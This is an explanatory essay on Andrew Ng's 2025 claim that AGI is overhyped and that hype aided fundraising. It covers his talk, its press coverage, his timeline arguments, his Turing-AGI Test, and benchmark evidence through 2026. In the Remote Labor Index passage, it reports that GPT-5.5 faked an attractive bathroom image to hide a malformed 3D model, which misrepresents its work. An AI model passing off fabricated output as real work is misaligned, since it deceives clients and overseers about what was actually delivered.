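# Andrew Ng's 2025 claim that AGI is overhyped and that the hype helps companies raise money

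## What did Andrew Ng say, and what was he answering?

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist, teacher and investor, and one of the best-known people in artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2025, taking questions after a talk to students in San Francisco, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has been overhyped" and that for a long time people would do many things AI cannot. About a minute later, in reply to a different person, he said that a handful of companies had exaggerated AI's power, partly to raise money. Retellings often combine the two remarks, as if Ng had called talk of AGI a way of raising money. The first remark is a forecast about technology (the capability claim), and the second is an account of what certain companies gained by exaggerating (the fundraising claim). AGI could be decades away even if nobody has profited from saying otherwise, and companies could have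 profited from a forecast that turns out to be true.

Ng was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and later ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu as its chief scientist. He co-founded Coursera, which offers university courses online, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he has taught machine learning to 8 million people and raised $100 million for a tutoring company called LearnVector. He is also an investor. Stanford eCorner's *The Near Future of AI* (2023) introduced him as an adjunct professor at Stanford and the managing general partner of AI Fund, a studio that builds new AI companies. Ng told the students in San Francisco that AI Fund starts about one company a month, and most of what he told them came from that work.

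AGI has no agreed definition, and Ng gave none that day. In a Fast Company interview in February 2026, he defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. This is a demanding standard, and some companies use looser ones. Ng had complained about that before the talk, as the headline of Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024) shows. A forecast that AGI is far away is much easier to defend under the strict definition than under the looser ones.

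### The occasion

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young startups, held its first AI Startup School in San Francisco on 16 and 17 June 2025. Its invitation, *Join us at AI Startup School*, described a free conference for 2,000 selected students and recent graduates. The event seems to have grown, since Kumar (2026), in *Providence To San Francisco*, and fedecarg, in *YC's First AI Startup School*, both put the number of students at 2,500. Ng was one of the speakers, as were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By fedecarg's account, Musk told the students that digital superintelligence could be a year or two away.

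Y Combinator has given two dates for Ng's talk. Its video description, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Andrew Ng* (2025) reproduces, gives 17 June, while the podcast listing, Y Combinator's *Andrew Ng*, gives 16 June with the same blurb. The 17th seems likelier because Ng mentioned that an earlier speaker had also talked about AI coding assistants. He seems to have meant Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, whose keynote CourseChunks' *Y Combinator (2025)* dates to 17 June. The video, Y Combinator's *Andrew Ng* (2025), went up on YouTube on 10 July and had about 429,000 views when the summary service Glasp recorded the count.

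The talk, "Building Faster with AI", is 44 minutes long, and the first 26 are prepared remarks. Ng argued that a startup's odds depend heavily on how fast it executes, and that AI had changed which steps are slow. He guessed that AI made engineers 30 to 50% faster at production code and at least ten times faster at rough prototypes, and said that deciding what to build had therefore become the bottleneck. He said one of his teams had just proposed staffing a project with two product managers for every engineer, and that he did not yet know whether this was a good idea. He also wanted everyone to learn to code, including his front-desk staff.

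Ng mentioned hype only in passing here. He said marketers had stuck the word "agentic" on everything in sight. He also said the publicity had gone to the makers of chips, cloud services and AI models, although the biggest opportunities had to be in the application layer, the products that other firms build on those models.

### The questions, in order

Two third-party transcripts record what came next. InfoCaptor's *Andrew Ng* has timestamps, while xiyuanyang-code's *Andrew Ng* labels questions and answers and uses text from another blog. Both contain speech-recognition errors. Each has "Dallas machine" for "dialysis machine", and in the second a hospital lets "MRI machines fly online". But they agree on the sentences about AGI and fundraising, apart from filler such as "you know".

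The first questioner asked whether people should develop AI tools or learn to use them better, and how they could "remain essential" as intelligence became "democratized". Ng was the first to mention AGI, saying, "I feel like AGI has been overhyped", and that for a long time there would therefore be "a lot of things that humans can do that AI cannot". He spent less than fifteen seconds on this and offered no definition, date or argument. The rest of his answer was career advice. He said the most powerful people of the future would be those who could make computers do exactly what they wanted, so students should stay on top of the tools, and they didn't need to worry about people running out of things to do.

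The "and so" is a little odd. Hype about AGI doesn't show that humans will keep an edge for a long time. If anything, a lasting human edge would show that AGI is overhyped. Ng was reassuring a student about work and assumed that AGI was far off, so we have to look elsewhere for his reasons.

The next person asked where computing power was heading. Some people wanted to ship GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, into space, and others were talking about nuclear-powered data centers. What did Ng think? He said he had been debating what to say to the previous question, the one "about kind of AGI", and would deal with both together. (The transcripts part company slightly here. In InfoCaptor's version he will answer "a little bit the last question", in the other he will "go over" it.)

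Ng then accused "a handful of companies" of hyping certain things over the previous two years for promotion, PR, fundraising and influence. He said they got away with saying almost anything because the technology was new and few people understood it well enough to check. In response, he had adopted a mental filter of watching for stories that make the companies building AI look more powerful. He called these hype narratives and gave four examples.

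| Hype narrative | Ng's verdict | What Ng said the companies gained |
|---|---|---|
| AI is so powerful that it might accidentally cause human extinction | "just ridiculous" | They looked more powerful, and it "helped certain businesses' fundraising goals" |
| AI is so powerful that soon nobody will have a job | Not true | They looked more powerful |
| A company that trains a new model will casually wipe out thousands of startups | Not true, though a few went under and Jasper, which sells AI writing software, "ran into trouble" | Nothing specific |
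| AI needs so much electricity that only nuclear power will do | Not true | Nothing specific |

The last of these addressed the half of the question about GPUs in space. Ng did not object to the idea ("go for it"), though he thought there was plenty of room left for chips on the ground.

The third narrative concerned Ng's own business. In a letter to readers, Ng describes venture investors who are scared to fund application companies because the next frontier model might make them obsolete. He concedes that new models will replace some thin products but says many valuable applications will survive for a long time.

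A third questioner asked which biases or overhyped narratives were the most dangerous. Ng replied that "the dangerous AI narrative has been overhyped", and that whether AI is safe depends on how people apply it. He complained about a recent Wall Street Journal article on AI escaping control, which he thought had sensationalized odd cases from a laboratory experiment.

The next two questions, on business and engineering, were about copycats and the cost of running AI agents. AGI came up again when somebody asked how AI would change education. Ng said the idea of a couple of years earlier, that AGI would arrive soon and make everything "all so easy", had been hype. He said teachers and students do complicated work, and fitting AI agents to it would keep people busy "for the next decade". That is the only number he gave in connection with the capability claim, and it refers to adopting AI in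 workplaces, so it is not a forecast that AGI is ten years away.

The next questioner raised economic inequality, and Ng answered that AI Fund had killed financially promising projects on ethical grounds. The final question was whether the public needed to be taught what AI can really do. In part of his answer, Ng accused certain businesses of promoting false dangers so that regulators would burden open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He named the California bill SB 1047 as an example. This time the benefit he alleged was protection from competitors, and he did not mention fundraising again.

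### Does the usual summary hold up?

The claim that AGI talk helps companies raise money misreports what Ng said. He said the story about human extinction helped with "fundraising goals", and none of his four narratives is a prediction that AGI is near. The difference matters because it changes what evidence is needed. To check Ng's claim, one would look for investors who were impressed by extinction warnings, rather than investors who were impressed by the promise of AGI, who are probably much easier to find.

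Still, the summary has some basis in what Ng said. He presented the whole answer as a follow-up to the AGI question. He began by saying that companies hyped "certain things" partly for fundraising, which could include forecasts of AGI. The story in which nobody has a job any more also comes close to describing AGI as he defines it, at least for intellectual work.

Ng had also made the connection explicitly in an earlier letter on DeepLearning.AI's website, *Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that AGI's huge potential value, and the difficulty of judging it technically, had tempted entrepreneurs to start companies on the argument that even a 1 percent chance of success could make them very valuable. He thought some of the hype of around a decade earlier came from "entrepreneurs promoting their companies". So the summary describes Ng's beliefs tolerably well, but it is a poor account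 of what he told the students.

The extinction argument also predates the San Francisco talk. boldstart's *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value* reports that he told a New York summit of CrewAI, a company that makes software for AI agents, that the idea of technology wiping out humanity had grown out of proportion and "makes them look more powerful". Both boldstart, a venture firm, and Ng had invested in CrewAI, as the post discloses. He did not name the companies in New York or San Francisco, and in San Francisco he pointed to no investor or funding round that a hype narrative had swayed. At that stage, the fundraising claim rested on his word as an industry insider, which is some evidence but gives outsiders little to check.

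### How the remarks spread

The press took up the first answer. Business Insider quoted it in July 2025, left out the fundraising remark, and grouped Ng with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Briefly's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says AGI is overhyped*, a digest of that article, drops "I feel like" and "and so", which turns Ng's opinion and the conclusion he drew from it into two flat assertions. The other speakers it quotes do not all agree with him. One says that large language models are "not a road towards what people call AGI", but another finds AI a little overhyped in the short term and "still underestimated".

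The Hans India's *Andrew Ng* did report the fundraising remark, but inaccurately. It quotes Ng as saying that a hype narrative "helped them raise money", words that appear in neither transcript. The sentence applies the quote to the stories about mass unemployment and wiped-out competitors, and omits extinction, the one narrative Ng had tied to fundraising goals. The article also describes him as addressing fears of superintelligent machines, when the student had asked about tools and careers. It presents his remarks on AGI, hype and fundraising together without showing that they came from separate answers.

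In the long thread about the video on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers, commenters mostly argued about whether quick prototypes are worth having, whether office staff should write code, and whether it makes sense to hire two product managers per engineer, rather than about AGI. Several people found the talk too basic, and others called it practical. One commenter thought Ng "gives the game away" in his first answer, but quoted the part about making computers do exactly what you want and left out the sentence about AGI. Another was angry that Ng had said "not a single word" about AI replacing people at work, though Ng had raised the subject himself to deny that it would happen.

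In late August, Fortune (2025) reported that "the AGI fever is breaking" in Silicon Valley and listed Ng with David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, as two people who had called AGI "overhyped". That was the last word of Ng's answer, and the article included little else from it.

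## Why does Ng think AGI is far off?

Ng gave the students no argument for the capability claim, but he has argued for it in letters on DeepLearning.AI's website and in interviews between about 2023 and August 2026. He sets a very high bar for AGI, and he lists things that today's systems do badly. Both points help to support the claim that AGI isn't here yet, but they give much less support to the claim that it is decades away.

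### A high bar

Ng defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he usually illustrates the definition with the same two tasks. In a January 2026 interview in Davos, summarized by InfoCaptor, he named spending five years on a PhD thesis and learning in minutes to drive a truck through a jungle. By August, on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, he was allowing the driver tens of minutes of practice in unfamiliar rainforest, according to The AI Corner. The thesis requires years of original work, while the driving requires picking up a new skill from almost no experience.

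Because the definition covers "any" task, a single task that people can do and AI can't is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. AI could be doing most of the world's office work by 2030, and Ng could still be right that AGI was decades away if jungle driving took that long. His forecast is therefore less useful to a student worried about a career than it sounds.

Other people use definitions that put AGI much closer. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth billions of dollars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Is Here and It Can Run Companies Too*. He asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off that was, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." Ng acknowledges that the distance depends on the definition, and said on the August podcast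 that under a loose enough definition AGI arrived thirty years ago.

### What today's systems do badly

Ng describes AI's shortcomings most fully in his letter *Don't Believe The Hype!*, which is undated but probably from late 2025. An 18-year-old had written to him, afraid that AI would leave no meaningful work to do by graduation. Ng replied that there would be plenty for decades. In the letter, he calls AI "amazingly intelligent" but also "incredibly dumb", and says he would not trust a frontier model by itself to prioritize his calendar, screen résumés or choose his lunch.

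"By itself" is an important qualification, because one of Ng's teams now has a decent AI résumé screener. It took a lot of customization, and Ng's first complaint is that engineers have to adapt the model to each application and work out how to get it the right information. He gave another example in *The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng*, an interview posted in June 2026. Coding agents did not know how to use software released after their training data ended, so Ng and a friend had been building Context Hub, which gives the agents up-to-date documentation.

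Models also learn badly on the job. A new recruiter improves after a few hundred résumés and some corrections from the boss, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Ng says developers have only a few, inefficient tools for getting a system to learn from feedback and repeated exposure to a task. This is probably his best point, since the truck example requires learning quickly from experience.

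He adds that models are much better with text than with anything else. At a summit, apparently in autumn 2025, he gave the rule of thumb that the closer a task is to pure text, the easier it is for AI (Masters of Scale, *Andrew Ng on winning the AI race*). Tasks with images or voice conversations are harder, though "not impossible".

Ng also points to context, meaning what people know about their work but haven't written down. When he uses AI for brainstorming, he gets one or two good ideas, two or three mediocre ones and about four terrible ones. He thinks the terrible ones come from missing information, such as how the customer's face looked when she heard the price. In 网易's *吴恩达最新播客*, a Chinese digest that quotes the August podcast in English, he calls this a long-term advantage that "no one's going to solve" in a few years.

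Ng may be right that AI lacks context that human workers have, and this is a decent reason to expect people to keep their jobs for a while, but it is a poor reason to think that human-level AI is far away. A brilliant new employee lacks context too, and we don't conclude that she is incapable of intellectual work. If companies recorded more of what happens in their offices and let AI see it, the gap would shrink without any improvement in the models.

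His last complaint is about how companies train the models. In NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, based on a November 2025 interview, he points out that training recipes are complicated and that people still do much of the work by hand. He says "there's no way" this process will lead all the way to AGI by itself. People have to prepare data and training for each set of things a model learns, and he thinks the public underestimates how much work that takes. If every new ability takes that much labor, a system that can do everything will take a very long time to build. But this argument only works while people do the labor, and the companies are trying hard to automate it.

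In Davos Ng said that no technology that exists today is a path to AGI by itself. AGI would need breakthroughs, and nobody knew what they were. He thought there was still "juice" to squeeze from the current approach by making models larger.

Ng's estimate that AGI is decades away seems to be an expert's intuition, not an argument that anyone can check. Everything on the list describes AI as it was when he spoke, without showing how fast it was improving. If nobody knows what the missing breakthroughs are, we can't tell whether they will take two years or forty. His intuition still deserves some weight, because he bet on very large neural networks when he started Google Brain, even though people told him it was a bad career move, and the approach was very successful.

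### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng has proposed a way to find out when AGI arrives. In his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he describes a "Turing-AGI Test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. It works like this:

1. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days and does not reveal it in advance.
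2. The test subject, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
3. The subject goes through training, for example as a call-center operator.
4. The subject then does the job, taking calls and receiving feedback along the way.
5. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The secrecy is meant to stop AI companies from tuning their models to the test, as they do, at least indirectly, when a test's questions are public. Ng also thinks that a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence, whereas a judge who can invent any job can test for generality. He wants to measure work rather than deception. He says that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

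The test's design suits Ng's complaints because a system that can't learn from feedback should do badly when it receives feedback over several days. But his letter leaves out many details, such as how many judges or jobs there should be, and an AI that passed as a call-center operator would have shown only that it could do that job. The test is also much easier than his definition, so an AI could pass every version of it without being AGI in Ng's sense. It covers only work that a person could do remotely in a few days, which excludes writing a thesis over five years and driving a truck.

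A reader raised a different worry on DeepLearning.AI's forum, in a thread named after Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*. The reader argued that any task a judge can score has to be built from familiar parts, so a model might pass by recombining patterns from its training data rather than by learning as a person would. This matters for whether AI understands what it is doing, but Ng mostly wants to know whether it can do the job. The reader conceded that such a pass would be "profoundly valuable".

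Nobody seems to have run the test. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* stated that, after decades of proposals, there was still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Ng said he would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because it would reduce the hype and make an investment bubble less likely. He did not predict when a system would pass.

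### Has his timeline moved?

In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter apparently from early 2023, Ng wrote that AI had made one year of progress in "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". *Don't Believe The Hype!* put AGI "decades away or longer". In February 2026 he said "we are closer than before, yet many decades away", as PYMNTS reported. That August he still said AGI was decades away.

Ng may not have shortened his forecast, though it looks that way. Fifty years is many decades, so his later statements are all consistent with the 2023 figure. His definition of AGI did change slightly. In 2023 he used one from Wikipedia that covered anything humans "or other animals" can understand or learn, and he has since left out the animals.

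Ng's view of coding has clearly changed. Asked in June 2026 what had gone faster than he expected, he said coding agents "probably took off faster than I would have guessed". He said the cliché that everything in AI changes every few months wasn't entirely true, but that it did feel true of coding agents. His own premises help explain why coding sped up first. Code is text, the relevant context is mostly in files, and a program can be run to see whether it works. The same reasoning suggests that other kinds of work could speed up once companies supply those conditions.

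Ng made a more awkward concession on a slide he showed at Stanford in autumn 2025. According to the slide, the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles every seven months, or about every 70 days for AI coding. Suppose an AI can manage one-hour tasks. A five-year thesis is roughly 10,000 hours of work, a little over 13 doublings away. Those doublings would take just under eight years at the seven-month rate and about two and a half years at the 70-day rate.

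I wouldn't put much weight on that sum as a forecast.

Trends can change, and writing a thesis is a much vaguer task than the ones researchers use to measure this trend. But anyone who accepts the trend on the slide and still expects AGI to take decades must think either that the curve will flatten or that something it doesn't measure, such as jungle driving, will delay AGI. It isn't clear from Ng's letters and interviews which he believes.

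### Will people run out of things to do?

In San Francisco Ng inferred from "AI cannot do everything" that "people will not run out of things to do". This doesn't follow, because the tasks left to humans could be few or badly paid. His argument needs a further premise about what happens to the value of the remaining work, and he gave one on the August podcast. Citing the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who break jobs into tasks, he said AI could do maybe 30 to 40% of many jobs, and that the remaining human part then becomes more valuable because it is an "economic complement" to the part that got cheaper. Two things are complements when people use them together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other.

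Whether this protects jobs depends on how much more of the product customers want. If AI takes over 40% of the work in a job without adding any human work, each worker can produce about 1.67 times as much (1 divided by 0.6). Employers then need the same number of workers only if they can sell 67% more. If AI takes over 30%, they need to sell 43% more, and if it ever did 90%, they would need to sell ten times as much. The argument depends on the capability claim because it gets much harder to sustain as AI's share of the work grows.

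Ng thinks software shows that demand for workers can keep up as they become more productive. IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) reports his remarks at a summit in New Delhi in October 2026, where he said that US job postings for software engineers were up because it is worth hiring more engineers when they are more productive. He expects other fields to follow. Some surely will, but demand for software may be unusually large. Companies don't file more tax returns, for example, when returns become cheaper to prepare.

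In Davos, Ng said that displacement in India's outsourcing industry "could be significant" if workers did not learn new skills fast enough. When the podcast's host suggested that young workers already looked more vulnerable, he blamed universities for preparing students for the jobs of 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026). The 网易 digest also cites US payroll data up to June 2026, which showed no sign of economy-wide job losses but put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds about 19% below trend. Better courses might help some of them, but won't help much if employers have stopped needing beginners.

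Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, is far gloomier than Ng. In December 2026 he called 40% "a very conservative estimate" of the share of jobs AI will take, according to *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026). Ng gave a similar number, but he was counting tasks within jobs, while Lee was counting whole jobs.

Someone can also share Ng's optimism about work without sharing his timeline. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and to require a lot of adaptation. If he is right, someone who thought AGI was close could have given much the same career advice to the student who asked Ng how to remain essential.

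## Has the forecast held up so far?

Eighteen months is too short to settle a forecast about "a long time", but parts of the capability claim can already be tested. People can still do many things AI can't. It is unclear whether this will last for decades, and most of the evidence since June 2025 makes it look less likely. If Ng also meant that company leaders had promised more than they had delivered, he was right in 2025, though the gap is much smaller now.

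### What can't AI do yet?

AI performance has changed the most in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, weeks after Ng's talk, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

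AI has also solved famous problems that no one had solved before. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In December, according to GeekRadar, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces. Either result would make an outstanding PhD thesis, so the thesis, one of Ng's two stock examples, no longer works in mathematics.

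Physics may be following the same trend. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Still, mathematics, like coding, suits AI because it is mostly text and a computer can check the answer. Ordinary paid work is a better test of generality. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record had reached 15.8% by July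 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath, scored only 20.8%.

The record score has doubled about every three months, but that can't go on for long, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and the next would pass 100%. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job, since a freelance project comes with a written brief and most jobs don't.

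In one strange failure, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good one even though the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with the human judges' figure of about 6%. The center attributes the difference to the AI judge's trouble with professional software, a weakness shared by the agents doing the work.

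The Center also found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. They couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes. This weakens the case for forecasting AI's progress from the length of the tasks it can do, as people might from the trend on Ng's Stanford slide. Whether AI can do the work of a thesis may depend less on the 10,000 hours it takes than on what the student has to do in that time.

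Ng's own examples of office work, such as prioritizing his calendar, were simpler than the tasks Epoch has tested. Epoch gave AI the regular work of its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require a model to gather context, which Ng thinks AI is bad at, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. Newer models came out in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model that does two-thirds of a job properly can save a lot of time, but someone has to check its work to find the parts it didn't do properly.

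The economist Basil Halperin had much the same experience at home when he asked GPT-5.6, by then no longer OpenAI's best model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but "I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours," he told Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). This suggests Ng's caution about leaving models unsupervised was still sensible in September 2026.

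AI companies see the same unevenness in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

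### Can AI learn from a little practice?

Ng's other stock example is learning to drive a truck through a jungle in minutes. This is hard because it requires controlling a machine in the physical world and learning from very little experience. A recent robot test involves both difficulties.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test has ten tasks, and it works like this:

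1. The model gets five practice runs at a task, each in a new scene.
2. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote during practice.
3. It then attempts the task in ten further scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, while Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did worse at household chores. Together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

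The test also bears on Ng's complaint that models learn badly on the job. The models in this test also had fixed parameters, and carried lessons forward by writing them down. That is a clumsy way to learn a physical skill, but it may be good enough for a lot of office work. The final scores don't show how much the practice helped, because a model might have played the piano just as well without it.

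Progress in robotics has been abrupt. Playground, a company that evaluates robots, tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% over the next three months, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real rather than simulated robots remain unsolved. But the two top-ranked systems are now language models, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Ng's rule of thumb that AI does best on tasks close to pure text still describes its strengths fairly well, but the abilities of models built for text seem to be carrying over to other fields.

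### Will it take decades?

What AI can't do in December 2026 is weak evidence of what it won't be able to do in 2046. The case that AGI is decades away would be stronger if some important ability had stopped improving, but it is hard to find one that clearly has. Even robots' precision, which seemed to have stalled, has improved recently. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, but then the leading system's odds, which Playground uses for ranking, rose 21-fold in three months.

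Ng's argument that training models takes too much human labor has also weakened. OpenAI's agents are now taking over some of that work. They completed 46% of the tasks researchers handed them in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figure probably overstates the agents' ability. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates frontier models, reach a similar view from outside the company in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They add in the title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

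Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they define AGI differently. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses the term to mean AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Ng's definition is more demanding, so Legg's forecast could come true without Ng being wrong.

The forecast of Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, is harder to reconcile with Ng's. Hassabis wants AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. If anything, that is harder than learning to drive a truck. Yet The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. Ng and Hassabis set similarly high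 bars, but their forecasts differ by decades, so they must disagree about how fast the technology will improve.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be closer to Ng's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Someone who shares Ng's outlook could fairly object that mathematics is unusually easy to check and therefore a poor guide to other fields. But AI research is also easier to check than most work, and if AI gets good enough at it to speed up its own development, progress elsewhere could follow.

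Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more cautious. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation, which is at least as demanding as Ng's definition of AGI, was 2040, fourteen years away. That leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so his forecast allows for Ng's, but he thinks it more likely than not that AI will meet Ng's definition sooner than "many decades" from now.

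More experts expressed views like Ng's in 2025. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. That agrees with Ng's view that breakthroughs are needed, though it doesn't show how long they will take. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was at least a decade away. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him complaining that the industry was pretending its agents were amazing when "it's slop".

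Karpathy's description of agents was reasonable when the best agents could complete 2.5% of freelance projects, but it is now out of date. His ten-year timeline may still be right. He called it "a very bullish timeline for AGI" and considered himself a pessimist only by Silicon Valley's standards.

These forecasters are not a representative group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work at the companies developing them. That is a reason to discount Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts somewhat, but it applies less to Patel's and doesn't explain why people's estimates have moved as results came in. Ng's estimate has stayed at decades, and the only result he has said would change his mind is an AI passing his test.

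### Did company leaders promise too much?

Ng's listeners in June 2025 had heard many predictions from the heads of AI companies. Barfield and Roytburg quote several, and Elon Musk made another at the event where Ng spoke.

| Who, and when | Prediction | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February 2025 | "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" | Too vague to be wrong |
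| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, by March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | It hasn't come by a strict definition, but "could" allows for that |
| Elon Musk, xAI, June 2025 | Digital superintelligence could be a year or two away | The first year has passed without it, and the second ends in June 2027 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, by October 2025 | 2025 is "the year of AI agents" | Premature, at least for paid freelance work |
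| Musk, by October 2025 | AGI in 2025 or 2026 | Wrong by a strict definition, unless it arrives this month |
| Amodei, by October 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Not true yet, with a year to go |

The leaders promised more than had arrived when Ng spoke. But most of their predictions are hard to refute because they are hedged or leave AGI undefined. Amodei's "could come as early as 2026" gives the earliest date he thought plausible, though a listener might easily mistake it for the date he expected. Musk's prediction of AGI in 2025 or 2026 is the only one in the table with a firm deadline that has nearly passed. He is about to miss it unless he meant something weaker by AGI than Ng does.

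Amodei's last prediction, that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things, is the most interesting because it is fairly specific and still open. AI doesn't meet that standard now, since it fails on most freelance projects and can't load a washing machine. But it is better than almost all humans at mathematics, and its success rate on those freelance projects has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The prediction sounded like hype in June 2025 and may well turn out to be wrong, but it no longer sounds absurd, which counts against Ng's suggestion that such talk was simply overblown.

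### Has AGI already arrived?

On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted on X that OpenAI's Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post in which he wrote 300,000. Roytburg reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus replied by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Jensen Huang obviously has a financial interest, since he sells the chips, but that doesn't show he is wrong. The standard he was using matters more, and he has used several. In March he accepted a definition based on creating a billion-dollar company. In late August, on an earnings call quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, he said, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI." This is an odd thing to say about *general* intelligence, because a calculator also beats people at many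 tasks. He didn't mention the billion-dollar company in the September post.

Huang's claim is doubtful even by his own standard from March. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody does it with an AI model or an agent does it alone.

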